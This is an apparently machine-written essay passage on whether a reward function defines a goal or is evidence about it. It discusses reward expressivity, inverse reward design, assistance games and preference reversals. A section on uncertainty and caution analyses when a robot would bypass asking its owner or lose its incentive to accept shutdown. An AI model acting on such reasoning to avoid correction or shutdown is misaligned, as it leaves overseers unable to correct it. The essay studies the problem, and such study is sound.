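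Most software can't be checked against an outside standard such as a calendar. Programming contests deal with this by accepting any code that passes a hidden set of tests. Contestants can still reasonably complain that the tests were too weak, because the tests define acceptance but are only evidence that the code works.

### A task that no reward expresses

In all of these examples, someone could describe the goal before anyone wrote a reward for it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general objection in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. They distinguish two questions, what the task is and how Alice can express it to Bob, and suggest treating reward as an answer to the second.

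A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these definitions, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward function here is one that can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a cleaning robot can illustrate it. Suppose the robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom, wiping the surfaces in each room with either a red cloth or a blue one. For hygiene, the owner wants it to keep a separate cloth for each room but doesn't mind which goes where.

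Suppose the owner tries a reward of 1 for red in the kitchen, 1 for blue in the bathroom and 0 otherwise. The first acceptable policy earns 2 per round trip. The other acceptable policy earns 0, less than the 1 the robot would earn by using a single cloth everywhere.

No other numbers work either. Let K(red) and K(blue) be the rewards for using each cloth in the kitchen, and B(red) and B(blue) the rewards in the bathroom. Per round trip, the acceptable policies earn K(red) + B(blue) and K(blue) + B(red), and the unacceptable ones earn K(red) + B(red) and K(blue) + B(blue). Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting only gives each room's rewards a fixed weight, so the totals stay equal.

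The owner's rule is short and definite, so the problem isn't vagueness. It also arises outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. For each of 200 tasks per setting, they ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Designers don't usually set random tasks, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem comes up in practice.

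### Richer states and narrower claims

The obvious reply is to enlarge the state to include the cloth that the robot used last. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for switching cloths and 0 for using the same one again, which expresses the rule exactly. Bowling and colleagues trace the original difficulty to their fifth axiom, because which cloth is better now depends on which one the robot used before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* also suggests using the algorithm to discover when a state description leaves out something the task requires.

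The same repair works for some attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mention a designer who prefers a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent should take the gamble, since the gamble averages 5.5. If the designer instead wants to maximize the expected square root of the total, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. In general, a reward that depends only on the current step cannot produce this ranking, but one that also depends on the running total can, by rewarding each increase in the total's square root.

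These repairs help the reward hypothesis more than the definition view. The owner compares the reward function with an existing rule and finds that the state must include the last cloth. If the reward defined the goal, it would not have needed repair.

A richer state also can't help when a goal violates one of the first four axioms. Suppose the owner wants the robot to remove as much dust as possible while keeping the risk of breaking something to 5 per cent or less. A slow clean removes 60 per cent of the dust and breaks nothing. A fast one removes 90 per cent with an 8 per cent risk, so the owner prefers the slow clean. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot cleans at all. The slow option removes 30 per cent of the dust on average, and the fast one removes 45 per cent with a 4 per cent risk, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers the fast clean. This violates independence,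 because mixing both options with the same third one, not cleaning, reverses the preference.

In a related result, Skalse and Abate prove that a designer with several separate aims can combine them in one Markov reward function only by trading them off at fixed rates, such as a set number of points of cleanliness for each point of risk. A reward function of this kind therefore can't combine cleanliness with a strict limit on risk.

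A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that such preferences are confused. It is a little odd to accept the fast clean only because the robot might not run, and an owner who saw this might agree to a fixed penalty for each breakage instead. Bowling and colleagues make a milder version of this point, noting that goals with constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal. But if "goal" only covers preferences that satisfy the axioms, the hypothesis is true largely because of how its defenders use the word. People also have good reasons to set limits, which are often easier to state and check than penalties.

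A narrower thesis avoids all these counterexamples. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is one fixed policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward function makes that policy optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. This result is not very useful, because a designer who could write down the right action for every state would not need reinforcement learning. Training also seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too.

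Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among the assumptions the field has taken for granted. They object most to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may not be comparable, and that nobody has a common scale for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, although a reward function has to supply one. They also cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. They recommend that researchers notice what a reward function commits them to and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they give up rewards.

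Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026, and the organizer, Hadi, describes the discussion in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. Michael DeWeese argued that brains do have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as apples and walks on the beach. He suggested that when people seem to violate the axioms, the cause may be the shortcuts that limited brains take. Abel replied that the commitments of the reward view are worth understanding whether or not one accepts it.

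If it succeeds, DeWeese's defence shows that rewards can represent more of what people want than the critics allow, but it gives no reason to think that any particular reward function gets those wants right. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward as one language for goals among others, and notes that its history has had less to do with what it can express than with what it makes easy to compute. That convenience is a good reason to write a goal as a reward, but doing so can still leave out part of the goal.

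An owner who writes a reward function for the cleaning robot must decide how much dust is as bad as a scuffed wall, and may never have thought about it. Suppose the owner picks a number, then sees the first scuff and wants to raise the number. The first number may have been a bad estimate of how much the owner already cared about the wall. Or the owner may have had no preference until seeing the scuff, in which case the first number wasn't an error and the second defines a new goal.

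## The view that reward is evidence about a goal

### Two roles for one signal

If the owner's first number was a bad estimate, the robot's rewards were evidence about something the owner already cared about. Paul de Font-Reaulx, of the University of Michigan, takes a similar view of the rewards in human and animal brains. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number as both the teaching signal and the target, but his May 2026 talk starts from the difficulty of finding anything in a person that fits both roles.

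A teaching signal has to be simple enough to be innate, while a target has to be something people want for its own sake, including complicated things such as their children's well-being. De Font-Reaulx calls this conflict the puzzle of reward and rejects two solutions to it.

Nativism holds that reward is the innate signal the brain produces in response to things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. This fits reward's role in teaching, but if the signal is also the target of learning, people do science and fall in love only to get more of it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. On the goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx finds in Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?*, reward is the satisfaction of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem. But people presumably learn these goals, and learning needs a target, which the goals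 were supposed to provide.

De Font-Reaulx himself argues that innate signals only train the brain's estimates of a hidden target, which he calls basic value. He compares this to seeing how far away an object is. Light from the object produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses that signal to update its estimate of distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Other information can also change an estimate of value. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

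The account also addresses a worry about nativism. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin distinguishes the same two roles but doubts that each person has a single reward function, because the brain seems to learn values through several systems that may use different reward functions. Several reward functions would mean several targets if reward is the target, but if rewards are evidence, several kinds of signal can inform one estimate, as when people use both sight and hearing to judge distance.

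The comparison with perception has another weakness. Anyone can check a judgement of distance with a tape measure, but it is unclear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness, and points out that we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world were holy. That seems right, but if nothing is holy, Kurt treats his signals as evidence when there is nothing for them to be evidence of. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a further question whether anything makes such estimates accurate.

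### When ordinary learning finds the hidden target

In de Font-Reaulx's formal model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent never sees θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible values of θ, and estimates the value of an action by averaging over those values. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value and the agent assumes that it does.

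An agent can sometimes find the hidden target without any of this machinery. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values, corrects the estimate V(s) after each step as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the difference between what the agent found (the reward plus the discounted value of the new state) and what it expected. The learning rate, α, sets how much of this difference the agent adds to its estimate. De Font-Reaulx's example is a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, with a reward of 1. If all the mouse's estimates start at 0 and α is 1, its estimate of the sound's value rises to 1. The next time, the mouse expects the cheese, so the difference is 0 and the estimate stays the same.

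If the mouse's reward is only a noisy signal of basic value, the same rule still converges on the right values as long as the signal is conditionally unbiased. This means that, for every kind of step, the signals average out to the basic value of that step:

E[o | s, a, s′, θ] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

The result also assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. The rule fails when the signal is systematically misleading. For example, if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learner ends up valuing sugar.

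The convergence result supports the evidence view less than it seems to. When the signal is unbiased, maximizing the expected signal is the same as maximizing expected basic value, so it makes no practical difference which one the learner does. The difference matters once the signal is biased and the learner can allow for the bias.

### Noise and bias

Suppose an animal finds a new kind of berry with a fixed but unknown basic value θ. Before the first taste, its belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each taste produces a reward equal to θ plus random noise with variance 1. The first reward is 2. The prior and the reward are equally precise, so the animal's estimate should move halfway to the reward, from 0 to 1, and the variance should fall to 0.5. In general, n rewards with average r̄ give an estimate of n·r̄/(n + 1) and a variance of 1/(n + 1). Three rewards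 averaging 2 give an estimate of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25.

Now suppose that θ is really 1, and that sugar adds 1 to every reward but the animal's model doesn't include this effect. The rewards still average 2, so with more data the estimate approaches 2 and the animal becomes more confident in the wrong value. After 99 berries the estimate is 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true value is almost ten standard deviations away.

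A better model would include an unknown bias, say with mean 0 and variance 1. The animal can then learn that θ and the bias add up to 2, but it can't learn from rewards how to divide that total, however many berries it eats. Its best estimate of θ is 1, and the variance never falls below 0.5. The estimate is correct here only because θ and the bias happen to be equal. To do better, the animal needs evidence that isn't affected by sugar in the same way, such as how it feels the next day.

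Reward models can have both random and systematic errors. Collecting more comparisons helps if raters sometimes click the wrong button. But if they all like confident answers more than they should, more comparisons from the same raters will only teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

### Byrnes's objection

*Reward Function Design*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, led to an argument about whether this distinction means anything for AI. A reader proposed in the comments that reward could be "constitutive", meaning it is what the agent optimizes for, or "evidential", meaning it is evidence about what the agent optimizes for. These are the definition and evidence views of the pursued goal.

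Byrnes replied that a reward function is just whatever occupies a particular slot in a reinforcement learning algorithm. How the trained agent relates to the contents of that slot is a question for computer science. With unlimited time in a small, fully explored environment, most algorithms produce an agent that maximizes the reward. Otherwise the agent may or may not care about the reward, or even be aware of it. Byrnes also asked who was meant to do the interpreting, since he cares what a piece of code will do, and how people interpret it doesn't change that. He wanted an example of an algorithm with constitutive rewards and one with evidential rewards, if there were algorithms of both kinds.

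The reader gave temporal-difference learning as an example of constitutive reward, because its value estimates predict the observed reward and the algorithm uses that same reward to correct them. For evidential reward, the reader described an agent that optimizes a hidden quantity and observes it with noise, but didn't know of a famous algorithm that fits this description well. Some Bayesian algorithms could be adapted to fit, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses similar ideas.

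Byrnes is right that calling a reward evidential does not change what the code does, but the reader's two kinds of algorithm can behave differently. Suppose each has tasted 99 berries and is then told that sugar added 1 to every reward and does no harm. The temporal-difference learner cannot use this information, and its estimate stays near 2 because the berries still produce rewards of about 2. The program that estimates θ can subtract the bias and cut its estimate from 1.98 to 0.99 without tasting another berry. The doughnut is a worse test, because an agent that pursued only reward might also lose interest if it expected the calories to make it ill later.

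It is harder to tell which kind of learner a person is. Byrnes thinks people's feelings about their innate drives match neither description well. He notes that many people avoid highly addictive drugs even though taking one would produce a large reward, and he attributes this to a gap between the reward function and the values people have learned from it. An evidentialist can say that these people know the reward would be misleading. But addicts often know this too and crave the drug anyway, so if the brain corrects for misleading rewards, it does so imperfectly.

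### Inverse reward design

Language models are usually trained without such a correction. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it, developers use a proxy in place of the reward that "exactly defines the intended objective", but the training procedure doesn't represent the difference between the two.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) designed a system that treats the written reward function as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She only has lawns and dirt paths in mind, so she never decides how bad lava is. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava to reach the target.

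Bridgman might have replied that a reward for crossing lava has no meaning yet. Inverse reward design turns a similar thought into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w be the weights that Alice writes for the different kinds of terrain, w* the weights she intends and M the training environment. The probability that she writes w is then

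P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path that a robot following w would take in M, and φ(ξ) records how much of each terrain the path covers. The expectation therefore measures how good the robot's behaviour would be by Alice's own standards. β measures her competence as a designer. When β is 0, she writes rewards at random, and when it is large, she nearly always writes one of the best.

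Suppose Alice can write only two reward functions, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass. If she prefers dirt, the dirt route is worth 1 to her and the grass route −2. With β = 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁻²), or about 95 per cent. If she prefers grass, the values are swapped, and she writes the dirt reward by mistake about 5 per cent of the time. A robot that starts with even odds and receives the dirt reward should therefore be 95 per cent sure that she prefers dirt. But it learns nothing about whether she hates lava, because the training environment contains none and her feelings about lava don't affect which reward she writes.

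A realistic calculation has to cover every reward function Alice could have written and what the robot would do under each, which takes too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they compared the written reward with a random sample of alternatives. In the second, they worked out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, then treated this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it herself. A larger β counts as more demonstrations.

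"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid in which the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector. For each square, it received 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. Its reward function was based on scores of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that took the reward literally ended up on lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The method also helped when two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The robot then went to a target that both sensors recognized.

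Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes called a lava square a target. The reward was computed from that label, which didn't show that the square was unusual.

To avoid the lava, the robots needed worst-case planning as well as inference. They gave each square the lowest score it had under any of a sample of plausible reward functions. This made them avoid everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the plausible reward functions, because adding a different constant to each one's totals can change which path has the best worst case. The team got the best results by using the average behaviour in training as the zero point.

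The method assumes that designers make independent, random mistakes. If they tend to forget the same kinds of thing, the robot's model of them is wrong in the same way as the model that left out sugar. The intended reward must also be among those the robot considers, and the original version considers only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction and assumes only that one can do Bayesian inference over the possible intended rewards. Another improvement is to let the robot ask questions. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the states it is most uncertain about, which could lead it to the gold as well as away from the lava.

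### A game in which only the human knows the goal

People reveal what they want through their actions as well as through the reward functions they write. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function. That function depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, so the robot has to infer θ from what the human does. The robot should not adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee.

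In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At first, the robot has no idea which values of θ are more likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Two staples earn the human 1.02, and one of each earns 1. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. But if the human makes one of each, the robot infers that they are equally valuable and makes 50 of both, which are worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best solution to the game, the human makes one of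 each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The human's action is therefore partly a message, and its meaning depends on the robot's model of what the human is trying to do. People giving feedback may well choose it with the recipient in mind, which makes it unlike a thermometer reading. If someone rates a decent answer harshly to teach the model to do better, the rating is misleading evidence for a system that treats every rating as a plain report.

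Later researchers call these games assistance games. Until recently they had solved only tiny ones, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant can't see the blueprint, which could be any of more than 10^400 possibilities, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the blueprint and the human's next actions, and plans with those predictions. With a simulated human, it built about 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158.

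The simulated human had to behave like a real one. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80 per cent of a house on average. Models that simply maximized reward had finished 99 per cent or more, and one that imitated people had finished 41 per cent. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest, at 75 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the assistant they tested on real people. Participants rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

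During training, though, a program that knew the blueprint gave +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. The assistant treated the human's actions as evidence about the blueprint, but the blueprint defined success. This was possible because the experimenters chose the blueprints. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The judge would know the task description, so an assistant would gain less by fooling the user. But the reward would still depend on the judge's verdict, which could be wrong about whether the task was done.

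Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot that infers goals can become impossible to correct. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. The human's next block can go on top or at the side if the goal is an L, but only at the side if it is the other shape. A robot that expects the human to ignore it assumes that a human who wants the L will choose the side half the time and one who wants the other shape will always choose it. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the other shape, seeing a block placed at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b).

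When b is 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot still bets on the L. If the human puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the L. Whatever the human does, the robot builds the wrong shape. The robot would do better if it assumed that the human was trying to communicate. Someone who wanted the L would then put the block on top, so a block at the side would mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal after one action. In general, assistance games remain too hard to solve exactly while a robot is running.

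### Uncertainty and caution

The reader who argued with Byrnes thought the distinction mattered because an agent unsure of its reward signal would hesitate before doing anything irreversible, since it might later discover that it had misjudged what was valuable. Some agents would hesitate for this reason, but uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make an agent cautious.

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a box of old letters and can throw it out. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this would be worth 2 to the owner and a 20 per cent chance that it would be worth −4. The average is 0.8, which is better than the 0 for leaving the box alone. If the robot can't ask and will never learn more, it should throw the letters out, just as if it were certain that doing so was worth 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this for their game. Once the human has stopped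 giving evidence, the best robot acts as if θ were equal to its average estimate.

If the robot can ask an owner who always answers correctly, it throws the letters out only when that helps, which is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. Asking is therefore worth an extra 0.8. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to show why a robot might let people turn it off. If the human presses the switch only when the robot's plan is bad, the robot loses nothing by leaving the switch working, and it gains whenever it is unsure about the plan. But the robot must treat the press as evidence about the plan. If it assumes the human's decision to press the switch is unrelated to whether the plan is good, waiting for the human is never better than choosing for itself.

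Deferring is less attractive when people make mistakes. If the owner answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, asking about the letters is worth 1.36, which is still better than acting alone. But if the robot is 98 per cent sure that the owner would want the letters thrown out, throwing them out is worth 1.88 and asking only about 1.76, so the robot doesn't ask. Sometimes this is sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But the 98 per cent may itself come from biased evidence, like the berry eater's confidence after 99 berries. A robot that is wrongly confident it has almost finished learning will stop asking when it most needs the owner's answers.

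Carey (2017) made this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that programmers' errors in the parameterized reward function can remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He suggests making safety depend on something smaller, such as one carefully checked module, rather than on a whole prior and reward function being right. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this kind accepts shutdown if it meets four conditions. Two are that the human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the system's information includes what the human has observed. Real users won't always meet the first condition, and a system could easily be wrong about what the human has observed.

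Even when uncertainty favours caution, the cautious choice is sometimes to act. If the cellar is flooding, leaving the box alone will destroy the letters as surely as throwing them out. Carrying them upstairs lets the owner decide later. An agent that values keeping its options open may therefore have to act quickly.

Knowing that its goal is only an estimate also doesn't make an agent safer once it has stopped learning. If it maximizes its average estimate of the reward, it is pursuing a fixed objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The paper proves that a designer who sends a k-bit message can convey at most k bits of this information. Its alternative to supplying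 so much information is to limit the agent's capabilities.

Designers can also add caution directly, as they did with worst-case planning in the Lavaland robots. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. The agent considers the reward for its task only when choosing among actions that the safety rewards allow. The agent does not need to be uncertain about its task, but designers still have to write the safety rewards and can make mistakes in those too.

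## Whether there is an intended goal to measure

Inverse reward design and assistance games both assume that a person has a goal, written as w* or θ, and that the system has to infer it. The calculations produce an estimate whether or not that goal exists, just as Kurt can estimate holiness in a world where nothing is holy. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people always have such a goal.

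### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets and asked which they would rather play. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play it.

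Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73 per cent) later asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair. Only 17 per cent ever chose a long shot and then asked more for the safe bet. The students felt as strongly about the choices they reversed as about the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

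Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the prize matters less. In a version with real payoffs, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot three times, then priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked him afterwards, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. A robot would get him the safe bet if it learned what he wanted from his choices, but the long shot if it learned from his prices.

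Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares measuring preferences with weighing objects. Two objects rank in the same order whether we weigh them against each other on a balance or separately. But people often rank options differently when they choose between them than when they price them, so a realist about preferences can't argue, as realists did for Avogadro's constant, that independent methods agree. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the options are complicated or unfamiliar. He quotes a baseball umpire who says that balls and strikes are nothing until he calls them.

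Later experiments traced about two-thirds of the reversals to people pricing the long shot too high, meaning that they would have chosen that amount of money over the bet. A realist could argue from this that people know which bet they prefer and are just bad at pricing. But as Slovic points out, calling the price too high doesn't show that the choice was the true preference.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals, and even tested whether it mattered that psychologists had run the experiments, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers finally eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have learned from the penalties to report a preference they had all along, or they may have formed a preference because not having one was costing them money.

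### What raters' answers measure

Developers of language models also ask people to judge things they may never have thought about. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs. The two methods gave conflicting results for 58 per cent of 500 pairs. This figure overstates the number of reversals because it includes pairs in which the responses got equal ratings but people preferred one in the direct comparison.

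In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same response more than once. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion. They call the second a constructed preference, because the rater could see the answer as balanced or as evasive, and the score probably depends on which came to mind.

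Some of these inconsistencies don't average out. On a set of prompts that people rated for harmfulness, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The result therefore depends on whose answers count as measurements, though this doesn't show that the new verdicts are right. Still, when two prompts meant the same thing, 71 per cent of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

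Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and participants didn't notice 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant praised the substitute as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. But some people gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen, so they had kept something of the preference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's explanations are unreliable than that they had no preference to explain.

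### Values as a pattern in rewards

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, think that people have real values but don't fully know them. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they note that people often say they thought they wanted something but were wrong. Like de Font-Reaulx, they treat the brain's reward signals as evidence about those values. Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that it is good. They then learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgust and lower their estimate of how good the dish is. Later they reflect that they would feel disgust at any insect, however good it was to eat, so the disgust is weaker evidence about their values and they raise the estimate again.

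In a later post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell explain what these estimates could be estimates of. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object, called a squirgle, that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the squirgle and predict that it will still be there later, because the pictures are easiest to describe as many views of one object. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values are likewise real to the extent that the person's rewards are easiest to describe as the product of one consistent valuation.

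Suppose someone feels content on 500 quiet evenings and irritated at 500 loud parties. "Values quiet" is a much shorter description than a list of a thousand feelings, and it also predicts the next feeling. If the feelings followed no pattern, no description would be much shorter than the list, and the person would have no value for their beliefs to be about. Wentworth and Lorell accept that human rewards might follow no pattern, in which case the sceptic would be right.

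On this account, Lichtenstein and Slovic's students may have had consistent values but misjudged them, since neither a choice nor a price is the value itself. Nobody has tested this by compressing a person's reward signals. Whether a person has consistent values probably also varies by subject. Someone's rewards may reveal a stable taste for quiet but no definite preference for or against neutral answers about Kanye West.

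The same idea distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. The squirgle on the screen can turn into a different one, but if a viewer notices a patch that was also in earlier pictures, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell think people's values often change when they grow old or have children, because their bodies start producing different rewards. But someone who thought they wanted power may find that they hate stepping on others to get it, and realize that they would always have hated it. The cleaning robot's owner who raised the penalty for scuffed walls could ask whether an earlier scuff would have been just as upsetting. If so, the first penalty was a mistake about a goal the owner already had.

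A reader of the post raised the case of rats that normally dislike very salty water but like it when they are short of salt. Their rewards reverse, but the shortest description may be that they always value keeping their bodies in balance, in which case their values haven't changed. The number of times an animal's values change over its life therefore depends on which description of them is shortest.

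Steven Byrnes disagreed most with what Wentworth and Lorell say about misleading rewards. They compare a drug rush to a television screen that turns half blue. The viewer concludes that the set is broken, and the drug user should similarly conclude that something is interfering with the reward. Byrnes replied that some people say they like the drug. He thinks this depends on whether they like the thought of themselves taking it. If they don't, perhaps for social reasons, they describe the craving as an intrusion. He gives the example of someone made tired by an allergy pill, who at first blames the pill and later says "screw it" and goes to bed. The tiredness is the same, but the person now treats it as what they want rather than as interference.

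The answer under the post is that people can value a drug separately from being someone who takes it, because the two thoughts produce different rewards. This fits Byrnes's cases but doesn't identify which rewards are misleading. Compression may not identify them either, because the rewards of someone who has taken a drug every day for thirty years are easy to describe as those of a person who values the drug. If the person's view of themselves determines which rewards count as evidence, their values are at least partly of their own making.

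### Wants without moral facts

The evidence view of the intended goal needs a fact about what certain people want, which is a psychological fact. It doesn't require moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. A burglar who trains a robot to open safes has an intended goal, even if it is a bad one, and a reward for loud drilling would be a wrong measure of it.

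Wentworth and Lorell say that values, like Harry Potter, correspond to nothing "out in the real world". One can still be wrong about them, as a reader can be wrong about what Harry Potter looks like. Moral facts wouldn't help much. If it were objectively wrong to care more about walls than about dust, we would learn that the robot's owner has bad priorities, not what those priorities are.

The evidence view requires the intended goal to be independent of how it is measured. Tal's test for realism about a mental attribute was whether it depends on the beliefs or methods of the people measuring it. A preference fails that test if it exists only because somebody asked for a price and would have been different if they had asked for a choice.

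### Opposite goals that fit the same choices

Even if people have definite goals, their behaviour may not reveal them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer wants to work out R but sees only the policy p(R).

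Suppose the robot's owner has moved to a bigger flat and sweeps the kitchen and hall every week but never the bedroom. At least four explanations fit this behaviour exactly.

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floors everywhere | Does what is best, except in the bedroom | Sweep the bedroom |
| Dirty floors everywhere | Does what is worst, except in the bedroom | Spread dust in the kitchen and hall |
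| A clean kitchen and hall and a dusty bedroom | Always does what is best | Leave the bedroom alone |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing |

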